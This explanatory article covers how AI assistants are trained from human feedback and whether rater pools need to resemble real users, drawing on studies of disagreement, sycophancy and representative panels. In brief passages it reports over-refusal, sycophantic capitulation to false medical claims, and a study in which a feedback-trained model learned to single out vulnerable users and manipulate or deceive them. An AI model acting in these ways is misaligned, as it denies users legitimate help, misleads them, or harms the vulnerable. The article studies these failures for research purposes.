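# Training AI assistants for diverse users: what can be learned without broad interaction data

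## How assistants learn from feedback, and whose feedback it is

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a large neural network that has learned from text. The assistant's behaviour comes partly from that text and partly from feedback. People compare its answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. Developers now supplement human examples and judgments with machine-generated ones and with written principles.

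The people who give this feedback, called the rater pool, are few, usually paid, and follow the developer's instructions. The deployment population, everyone who uses the assistant after its release, is far larger and more varied in language, situation, aims and values. A developer can learn about that population from interaction data, the records of real people's requests, replies, complaints and ratings when they use an assistant. But no such records exist before an assistant has users, and the first ones come from whoever signed up early. Developers therefore need to know which good behaviours carry over from the rater pool to the deployment population.

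### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from a Llama 3.1 model, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

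The standard account of the steps in between is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The first step was fine-tuning on example answers. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Imitation teaches a model to answer, but examples don't show which of two passable answers is better, or what to avoid.

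Comparisons supply that information. For each of about 33,000 further prompts, the model produced four to nine candidate answers and a contractor ranked them, which yielded six to 36 pairs per prompt. These rankings are preference data, meaning records of which of two or more answers to the same prompt a judge thought better. According to Lambert, the main reason for collecting preference data is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

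The developers then trained a reward model on the comparisons. This is a second language model, altered to take in a prompt and an answer and output a single score. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant answered some 31,000 prompts from customers, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant to favour high-scoring answers. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the fine-tuned model it started as, because an assistant trained only to raise its score ends up exploiting the reward model's errors. No person rated the answers in this step, so whatever the reward model had learned from the contractors, including their quirks, shaped the assistant's answers to prompts that no contractor had labelled.

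The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its effect was large enough that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Training pipelines have since grown longer. Lambert describes many rounds of training, with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming taking up a growing share of the computing. This kind of training needs no raters because a program can check a proof or run code. Programs can't check tone, tact or the decision to decline a request in the same way, so developers still depend on somebody's judgment of which answer is better in these areas.

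### What the reward model assumes

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for answers A and B. Suppose a user asks how to sleep better, and A scores 2 while B scores 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 out of 100 judgments will favour A. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, and equal scores would give each answer an even chance of being preferred.

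Training fits the scores to the raters' choices. For each pair, the developer computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the rater picked A and about 1.31 if the rater picked B. The training algorithm changes the model to lower the average loss, so a surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one.

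The formula doesn't account for who is judging. It assumes one shared scale of quality, on which every answer has a position and raters differ only by chance. If a third answer C scores 0, then A must beat C 88% of the time, whoever is judging. Lambert points out that real preferences need not fit this pattern. And if half the raters firmly prefer A while the other half firmly prefer B, the best-fitting scores are equal, just as they would be if no rater had a preference. This matters most for questions on which people's values conflict. Yet *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that many of the datasets for this stage of training assume a single shared scale.

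Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular shortcut that trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. But it is derived from the same formula and keeps the same shared scale.

### Who has given the feedback

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It screened candidates partly on how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a loose cutoff at 75%. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. About 96% of the training data was in English.

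Even in this selected group, Ouyang and colleagues found that two contractors agreed on the better answer only 72.6% of the time. That rate was normal for such work. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers comparing summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of that disagreement was carelessness or chance, because a majority vote of three labelers matched the researchers' own choices 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. It is harder to know how much of the InstructGPT disagreement came from such errors and how much from real differences of opinion, because the developers saved money by having only one contractor label most comparisons.

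Ouyang and colleagues say the model reflected other people's preferences as well as the contractors'. They name the researchers, who wrote the labeling instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room, and OpenAI's customers, whose prompts determined what the training covered. Most of those customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The instructions could noticeably affect the model's answers. When somebody asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the unknown factors. The researchers suspected this was because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

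Other early pools were similarly small or narrow. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a core group of around 30 workers for Anthropic's first assistant of this kind. About half of them, some 15 people, came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, and usually supplied 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons each week. They were paid per task, not per hour, which encouraged them to do more tasks and keep conversations short. DeepMind used a larger group for its assistant Sparrow, but *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that all of them lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and that 81% were white.

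The German non-profit LAION drew on a wider group of people with OpenAssistant, for which more than 13,000 volunteers contributed prompts, answers and ratings in 35 languages. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, half of the data was in English, 20% in German and 10% in Spanish. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that the 270 contributors who answered a survey on the project's Discord channel were overwhelmingly men, though very active contributors were also more likely to see the survey. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, compare answers from two anonymous models, again mostly in English. Academic researchers have gone furthest in choosing participants for their variety. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) gathered feedback from 1,500 people and compared its pool with the early industrial ones, several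 of which were much smaller.

Commercial annotation has become an industry. Surge AI, whose customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, took in $1.2 billion in 2024, and Reuters reported in 2025 that it had contracted with more than a million labelers. In a typical purchase of preference data, according to Lambert, the developer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers weekly batches for perhaps six weeks. A smaller contract costs around $500,000, and the developer often throws out much of the early material. Companies usually keep private who the raters are and how many judged a given model's answers. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, estimate the number of raters behind today's leading models at roughly a thousand, but this is an order-of-magnitude guess. Surge's labeler total is not a check on that estimate, because its labelers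 do many kinds of work besides comparing answers.

By any of these counts, users far outnumber raters. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026, which is 30 million for every contractor who worked on InstructGPT and 1,200 for every labeler Surge had signed up. A small group can still represent a large population if it is drawn at random, which is how pollsters estimate the opinion of a whole country from one or two thousand people. The contractors and volunteers who trained assistants were not chosen that way. But where a question has one right answer, a few careful raters may be enough. Whether a small pool does harm therefore depends on the behaviour the developer wants to train.

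### Three behaviours

An assistant should tell a parent which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, so that the parent can store them apart, but it should refuse someone who wants to use the gas on a neighbour. Refusal calibration means refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, including those that look harmful. The common failure of overly cautious assistants is over-refusal, which means declining a request that deserved an answer. Ouyang and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2022, when they were considering whether to train their models to refuse at all.

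Suppose a user with a cold asks whether antibiotics will help. The assistant explains that they will not, because viruses cause colds. The user is annoyed and insists that antibiotics have always worked before. Honesty under pressure means keeping to a well-founded answer when the user objects, insists or is upset, and changing it only for good reasons, such as a new symptom that points to a bacterial infection. Apologising and agreeing would be sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or frankness. Lambert counts sycophancy among the biases that enter preference data unnoticed, since raters also like agreement and flattery.

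In the last case, a woman asks whether to move her widowed father into a care home or into her own home. Some families see taking him in as an unquestionable duty, while others give more weight to his independence, or to her marriage and work. Value pluralism, as a trained behaviour, means representing or serving different reasonable values instead of imposing one set. A developer cannot achieve this just by finding the right raters because, as Ouyang and colleagues concede, no single system can match everyone's preferences at once.

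InstructGPT offers some early reason to think that developers can train some of these behaviours without data from many kinds of users. Almost all its training data was in English, yet it could follow instructions in French, although it sometimes replied in English. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. The researchers also divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the unfamiliar group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. But the new contractors came from the same vendors as the old ones, and the labelers in all five groups had passed the same screening, so these results are evidence only that training carries over from some contractors to others. Ouyang and colleagues left open how their models would do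 with broader groups of users, and on prompts where people disagree about what the assistant should do.

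## Deciding which behaviours depend on who the users are

A developer who says that a good behaviour "only emerges under diverse users" could mean any of four things:

- Users define the right behaviour. If an assistant should reflect the spread of opinion on a question, the right answer depends on what people think, and it changes when they change their minds.
- The right behaviour is the same for everyone, but only certain users or situations set off the failure. An assistant might give every rater the correct dose of a drug, then give in to a user who claims to be a doctor and insists on the wrong one.
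- A handful of conversations shows that a failure exists, but cannot show how common it is.
- An assistant can learn the behaviour only from the data of many different users.

Only the claim about learning implies that a developer must gather data from many users before training, and it doesn't follow from any of the other claims. A developer may be able to teach a behaviour with a few hundred written examples even if its definition, its failures or its failure rate depend on who the users are.

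### What changes between training and deployment

Statisticians speak of distribution shift when the cases a model meets in use differ systematically from the cases in its training data. For an assistant, a case consists of a user u, a request x, the history h of the conversation so far, candidate answers a, and a judgment j of which answer is better. The probability of a case is a product of four factors:

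P(u, x, h, a, j) = P(u) × P(x, h | u) × P(a | x, h) × P(j | u, x, h, a)

The factors describe who is asking, what they ask and what came before, which answers are available, and which answer the judge prefers. In training, a rater rather than the user who wrote the request often judges the answers, so the last factor can differ between training and deployment even if the others don't.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses a similar product, without a separate term for history, to make DPO less sensitive to such shifts. It distinguishes changes in the mix of groups, in the prompts each group writes and in the preferences each group holds. It keeps the candidate answers fixed, because no new answers are added to a finished dataset. After release, the newly trained assistant writes the answers, so this factor changes too.

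When users define the right behaviour, a change in the mix of groups can shift the overall judgment even if no individual's preference changes. Suppose that 90% of younger people and 20% of older people prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one. A rater pool that is 80% young would favour the blunt answer by 76% to 24%, but a user population that is 40% young would favour the tactful answer by 52% to 48%.

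Certain users or situations can trigger a failure even though the correct judgment is the same across users, requests and histories. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) kept each medical question and a false claim about it constant, and varied who made the claim, when, and with what support. Five models answered 500 questions under 48 combinations of conditions. They gave in to the false claim 2.53% of the time when it came in the user's first message, and 6.99% of the time when the user raised it after a correct answer. When users challenged an answer, the odds that the model gave in were 2.62 times as high for a self-described physician as for a layperson.

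The conditions also affected one another. Citing a made-up source made a false claim more persuasive in the first message but less persuasive in a later one, so a developer can't test one factor at a time and add up the effects. The results may not hold for other models. As Ping and colleagues note, the earlier SycEval study found that models gave in more often when the false claim came first.

Frequency is a matter of weights. If c stands for a combination of user, request and history, and f(c) for the chance of failure in that combination, then

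failure rate = sum over all c of P(c) × f(c).

An experiment can measure f(c), but P(c) has to come from records of real use or from a guess. For example, in a group of users who all believe a false medical claim, some may raise it only after the assistant has answered correctly. Using the rates above, the same models would have an overall failure rate of 3.0% if one in ten users did this and 6.5% if nine in ten did.

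Real shifts seldom change only one factor. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on preference datasets they had not been trained on and found that they performed worse. But the datasets differed in their prompts, in the style and source of their answers, and in how they were labelled, with some recording people's choices between two answers and another using scores from GPT-4. The drop therefore can't be attributed to any single difference.

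### Whether an assistant can learn without many users

Where users define the behaviour, a developer has to find out what people think, but can do so by asking them. In *CoVal*, OpenAI researchers Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected rubrics from a crowd, which were explicit criteria for what makes an answer to a contested prompt good or bad. Scores based on these rubrics predicted human rankings that had not been used to create the rubrics. This method needs many people, but no records of anyone using an assistant. For some questions, an existing opinion poll would be enough.

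When particular situations trigger a failure, a developer can write examples of those situations. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked models for false medical information, such as an explanation of why one drug is safer than another when both names refer to the same drug. GPT-4 complied in all 50 cases. The researchers then fine-tuned two smaller models on 300 such requests, each paired with a clear rejection. One of them, GPT-4o mini, went from rejecting 12 out of 100 similar requests about cancer drugs to rejecting all 100, though its fine-tuning data included no cancer drugs. The improvement also carried over to requests about singers, writers and places with two names. However, the two tuned models complied with only 15 and 12 of 20 reasonable requests.

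Developers who need real conversations to measure how often an assistant fails may still be able to correct the failure with synthetic data. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic reported that its assistant was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships. Willison (2026) quotes a passage that puts the rate at 9% across all guidance conversations and 38% in those about spirituality. Anthropic created synthetic training data based on the situations in which the relationship failures occurred. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often in relationship guidance as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas. The synthetic data may not explain all of this improvement, because the two models also differ in other ways.

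Training on data from many users can even teach a model to behave harmfully with some of them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes experiments in which a model learned from the approval of simulated users, some of whom approved of harmful answers. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from context and behaved harmfully with them, while treating everyone else normally.

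The best evidence that an assistant does need its own users' data comes from *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026). They took the English requests from WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models, and grouped them by date, by location and by user group (how early and how heavily people had used the service). They fine-tuned small models on one group and tested them on another, for instance training on requests from Tokyo and testing on requests from California. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of the same base model fine-tuned on data from the test group. Models trained on a different user group lost 87% of comparisons and won 2%. Models trained on a different location lost 88% and won 1%.

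These results are lopsided, but differences between the groups' requests may not fully explain them. By one measure of similarity, requests from different user groups resembled each other more than requests from different periods did, yet models trained on an earlier period lost only 44% of comparisons and won 37%. This margin may be narrow partly because the opposing models' training data also covered the earlier period. Each training set included the answers OpenAI's models had given that group, so the answers varied along with the requests. The experiment measured general quality in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, not refusal, honesty or the handling of contested values. Seegmiller and Preum also did not test a deliberately varied training set against data from the target group. Their results give good reason to doubt that data from one narrow group of users can replace data from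 another, but they don't show whether well-chosen examples could.

A developer can also prepare for users without knowing exactly how many belong to each group. Jian and Yang train a model for the worst mix of groups within a chosen distance of the training mix, and allow for changes in prompts and preferences too. This can give more weight to a small group, but it can't add a group missing from the data. In a simplified setting, Jian and Yang prove a bound on the trained model's error that shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples from that group.

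### Three roles for a rater

Whether a rater pool must resemble the users depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters who extend the designers' judgment answer as the designers would if they had the time, and the designers may overrule them whenever they like. Raters who supply evidence give the designers independent reasons to believe something about the facts or about what a community thinks. Raters who hold authority settle the question because of whom they represent, and the developer should follow their decision even if the developer disagrees.

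| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement among raters means | What a representative pool is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers do | Error | Nothing |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Usually error | Little, though a varied pool notices more kinds of harm |
| Evidence about opinion | A sample of the community, or people who know its views well | The spread of opinion itself | Estimating that spread |
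| Authority | A random, representative group | A dispute that needs a fair procedure | Making the decision legitimate |

InstructGPT's contractors were screened for agreement with the researchers, so they were extending the designers' judgment. Coyne argues that Anthropic's early workers were closer to supplying evidence, because the company let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them for agreement. A developer can't treat a pool of workers as an authority while removing those who disagree with the designers, because the pool's decision gets its weight from the workers' independence. A pool can more easily be both a source of evidence and an authority. People accept a jury's verdict, for example, partly because juries tend to get the facts right and partly because of how courts choose jurors.

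The survey described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) shows how hard it can be to tell these roles apart. OpenAI asked over 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the intended behaviour, and made changes where the two disagreed. By Coyne's criteria, these people held authority only if they were representative and OpenAI had agreed to be bound by their views. A company that chooses which objections to act on is collecting evidence. If it presents the result as the public's decision, it appears to hand over responsibility for a decision it made itself.

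Some raters have no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found one who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a dataset of harm ratings, leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Leaving them out makes sense if the ratings are used as evidence about facts. But if the raters are meant to decide what counts as harmful, it denies some of them a say and would tilt the outcome, because the inconsistent raters also tended to judge prompts less harmful. For a developer estimating public opinion, the inconsistency is worth recording because it suggests that many people have no firm view.

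People disagree about what honesty requires. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the short instructions that PRISM's participants, who came from 75 countries, had written for an imagined assistant. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. How an assistant should support its answer and how much room it should give to dissent partly depend on these preferences, but whether a drug dose is safe does not. A developer therefore has to split "honesty" into smaller questions before choosing raters, as Coyne recommends for broad values in general.

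Splitting the question helps less with Coyne's example, whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election. Coyne treats this as a matter for authority, even though the question has a correct answer, because refusing to give it has political consequences. But a representative group could then vote to withhold a plain fact from a user who asks for it. Coyne allows that an authority's discretion may have limits but doesn't say what they are, so a developer who cares about honesty would have to set a limit here.

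### Working through three requests

A programmer asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The request is harmless, so the designers can decide without a survey that the assistant should answer it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people disagree about an assistant's guardrails in general, but no plausible view of guardrails rules out this answer. Finding the harmless requests that an assistant wrongly refuses is harder. A small group of writers will think of killing a process but may miss alarming slang from a trade or hobby they don't know, so it is useful to collect requests from many kinds of users.

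Training needs much less interaction data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports an experiment that put example refusals before each request to Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered 58% of the safe but dangerous-sounding requests in the XSTest benchmark when the examples contained only a statement of refusal, and 81% when they contained only the reason for refusing. With reasons only, its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 6% on one test but rose from 1% to 6% on another, so a developer has to test safe and harmful requests together. Real requests make that testing more realistic. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI evaluated models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

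If a user wants to take two medicines that both contain acetaminophen and insists that the double dose is safe, medical guidance defines the right answer, whatever the user or the public believes. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026), a test made up of 600 scripted conversations, uses the safe position from public health guidance on questions with a clear consensus, and a physician checked every case. Across 20 models, 5.9% of answers to the opening question agreed with the unsafe belief, rising to 58.5% after the user cited personal experience and 75.7% by the final demand for agreement. The scripts were enough to find this failure, but testing only the opening questions would have missed nearly all of it.

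For training, the developer could write some conversations in which the user pushes back and the assistant keeps to the safe dose, and others in which the user has a good reason and the assistant should change its answer. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a small set might be quite effective, although their requests contained no repeated pressure. Scripts can then test whether the assistant holds firm. Estimating how often it will fail in use requires real conversations, because every MedPRESS user keeps pushing for all five turns, while real patients may accept the first answer or argue in ways the scripts don't cover.

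The third user asks whether abortion is wrong. Medical and legal experts can settle what the procedure involves and what the law allows, but no expert can settle the moral question for everyone. If the developer wants the assistant to report what people think, the right answer is what a representative survey of the relevant country finds. If the developer is deciding whether the assistant should take a side at all, Coyne's account supports giving a representative group real power over the decision, or else having designers openly accept responsibility for it. In either case the developer must choose which population counts, since a worldwide sample and an American one could give different answers.

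To find failures, the developer should show the assistant's answers to people on different sides, because a slanted answer can look neutral to someone who shares the slant. The developer can then train the assistant on written examples of the form of pluralism it has chosen, using survey results where the assistant has to report opinion. Interaction data becomes more important if the assistant should also adapt to the person asking, for example by distinguishing a student writing an essay from a woman deciding whether to continue a pregnancy. Real requests may give fewer clues about this than invented ones. The final test needs raters from each side and separate results for each, because an average could hide that one side finds an answer fair and the other finds it insulting.

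## Choosing who rates the answers

To find out whether the choice of raters matters, researchers need answers judged by many different people and a record of who those people were. Commercial preference data rarely includes either. Much of the evidence for and against varied rater pools comes from DICES and PRISM, two public datasets that include both.

### Different people, different judgments

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google researchers collected ratings of conversations in which workers had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the main set, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations for harm, bias, misinformation, political content and other concerns. Most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white raters in each of three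 age groups. They later dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. A companion set of 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings per conversation, from people in the United States and India.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) discusses one of the conversations, in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 remaining raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters. If a developer took a majority vote of three people, the result would be "unsafe" about 78% of the time with raters like the Black participants and about 30% with raters like the white ones.

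This conversation was picked as an illustration. With only 23 Black and 25 white raters, the gap of 34 percentage points has a margin of error of about 27 points. But *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) cites an analysis of DICES that also found significant differences by race and gender, with white men more likely to call a conversation safe.

PRISM covers more countries and lets participants choose the topic. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* describes recruiting 1,500 English-speaking participants through the online research marketplace Prolific in late 2023. The British and American samples roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and 33 smaller national studies cover other countries. Coverage is still uneven. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that the African participants came from a single country.

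Each PRISM participant filled in a survey about their background and views, then held about six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something people in their community disagree on. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they had rated highest. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored answers, but participants could choose only among answers from these existing models.

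PRISM used these scores to simulate a small group choosing one model for everybody. Each simulation drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the American sample, found the model that group rated highest, and checked how well the whole sample liked it. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 men tended to make worse choices for the population than mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people made slightly better choices than mixed groups for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who were not white. Even the most popular model was the participant's favourite only 45% of the times it appeared, usually alongside three others.

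### Training on one group's ratings

While people in that simulation chose among finished models, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained new models on the ratings of different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Many of the prompts came from collections of harmful or biased requests, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering, so that raters would see a wide range of problems. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

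About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed 85.3% of the time. This measure counts even a 4 and a 5 as a disagreement, but three people picking points at random would differ 96% of the time. When individual raters judged an answer emotionally aware, they also judged it toxic about a fifth of the time.

Some ratings differed by group. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they most likely describe the odds of giving a higher rating, not the gap between average scores.

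The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each group's ratings. Each comparison used equal amounts of data from the two groups. GPT-4o mini scored the resulting models' answers. The researchers also varied how they incorporated raters' judgments into the training data, and compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The table shows all these differences on the same scale, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

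| Change in training | Effect on the model's answers |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 less toxicity |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | 0.046 more emotional awareness |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | 0.049 more emotional awareness |
| Five-point scale instead of a two-point one | 0.044 less toxicity |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | 0.084 less toxicity |
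| DPO instead of GRPO, training for both qualities at once | 0.139 less toxicity |

Ali and colleagues say the technical choices had stronger effects than the choice of group, but they report the technical effects as percentages of the total reduction in toxicity (22% for the finer scale and 53% for keeping all ratings). In absolute terms, the rating scale mattered about as much as the choice of group, and the treatment of disagreement mattered roughly twice as much.

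Researchers tried five ways of handling disagreement between raters. Compared with the original model, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings of each answer by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and using only the first rater's score by 0.146. Keeping only the answers on which everyone agreed reduced it by 0.039, but this rule threw out about 85% of the answers. The amount of data can't explain all of the differences, because averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating even though it leaves one rating per answer, as using the first rater's score does. An average still reflects one person's strong objection, which a majority vote would discard.

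The group results are harder to interpret. In each comparison, the model trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original answers more harshly scored better. This may be only because stricter raters gave the models more to correct. The scores came from GPT-4o mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The reported tests didn't ask Black or conservative participants which model they preferred, so the experiment shows that a group's ratings affect a model, but not that the model then serves that group better.

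The size of that effect may also depend on the topic. Every prompt concerned gender, and men and women have more reason to disagree about gender than about, say, how to sleep better. The participants came from two wealthy Western countries and included relatively few conservatives and older people. The models were also much smaller than those behind leading assistants.

### Training on a representative panel

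Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, asked whether a more representative pool of raters produces a model closer to the public's values. Sortition means selection by lottery, as in many citizens' assemblies. The researchers began with the 1,394 PRISM participants whose ratings they could use, and used American population figures to set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 people.

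Many panels of 145 would do so. The lottery gives each eligible panel a probability, chosen to make the lowest chance any person has of being picked as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. This keeps people with rare combinations of traits from being left out of nearly every panel.

Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel" they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons. For the "soft panel" they kept all 1,394 raters and weighted each by their chance of selection. If L(i) is the average training loss on rater i's comparisons, p(i) is that rater's chance of selection and k is the panel size, then

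hard-panel loss = (1/k) × sum of L(i) over the panel's members

soft-panel loss = (1/k) × sum of p(i) × L(i) over all raters

The hard-panel loss, averaged over every panel the lottery might draw, equals the soft-panel loss because rater i has probability p(i) of being on the panel. Both versions also give each rater's comparisons a fixed total weight, so raters who rated more answers don't count for more.

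The researchers trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on each version. For comparison, they also trained models on all of PRISM without weights and on data from the 230 people in PRISM's own representative American sample. To judge the results, they used a list of 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers.

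In the largest models, the hard panel beat the full pool in 61.8% of comparisons and PRISM's American sample in 57.6%. The soft panel beat the full pool in only 52.0%. The order was the same at all three model sizes, and the soft panel's small lead over the full pool grew with model size.

Training on a tenth of the raters therefore worked better than training on the whole pool, but representativeness may not be the main reason. If it were, the soft panel should have produced about the same gain, since it pursues the same objective on average. Repetition is another possible explanation. Every model received the same number of training updates, so the hard-panel model went through its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the full-pool model went through its 57,750 twice. When Sana and colleagues retrained the hard-panel model with fewer updates, it still came first, with a slightly smaller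 lead, but it was still trained on each comparison about 12 times. They did not include a model trained on ratings from 145 people picked at random, which would have tested this explanation.

The researchers drew only one panel for their main experiments, so its result may also be partly luck. Only 56 of its 145 members had taken part in PRISM's American study. It is odd that a largely non-American panel with American proportions of age, religion and so on would represent American values better than Americans do. The soft panel's small advantage is more credible evidence about representativeness, although giving each rater equal weight may account for part of it.

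### How much a rater's background explains

Developers usually recruit for variety by age, gender, ethnicity and country, on the assumption that people who share these traits judge alike. Ali and colleagues measured how far they do with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares actual disagreement with the disagreement one would expect if ratings bore no relation to the answers:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

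An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both men and women. This means women disagreed with each other 62% as much as they would have by chance, so knowing that a rater is a woman is little help in predicting how she will rate a particular answer.

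Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (*Beyond Demographics*, 2025) tested whether a model can predict people's ratings from their background. They combined five datasets, including DICES, in which Americans had judged texts for safety, offensiveness, politeness, intimacy or sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B, set up much like a reward model, to predict each person's ratings. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

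When the raters also appeared in the training data, their background improved the predictions somewhat, and their ID number improved them much more. Adding background to the ID number helped very little. For new raters, background barely helped. The improvement from background had come mainly from people whose unique combination of traits identified them as an ID number would, such as the only Black man in his early forties with a graduate degree. However, Orlikowski and colleagues note that an earlier study of a different dataset found background more useful than ID numbers.

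Movva and colleagues measured how closely each DICES rater's safety ratings correlated with GPT-4's. These correlations often varied as much within groups defined by race and gender as they did across the whole pool, which suggests that race and gender explain little of the variation. The standard deviation was 0.107 across all raters and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups. No group agreed with GPT-4 significantly more or less than the others, but the groups were too small to rule out a meaningful difference.

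Newer results on the same data suggest there may be one. *AltRA-Test* (2026) reports that four AI judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, agreed with the DICES raters as a whole well enough to pass a statistical test. When the researchers repeated the test in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three failed with Latino raters. These failures all depend on the judgments of the same few people, so they are weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

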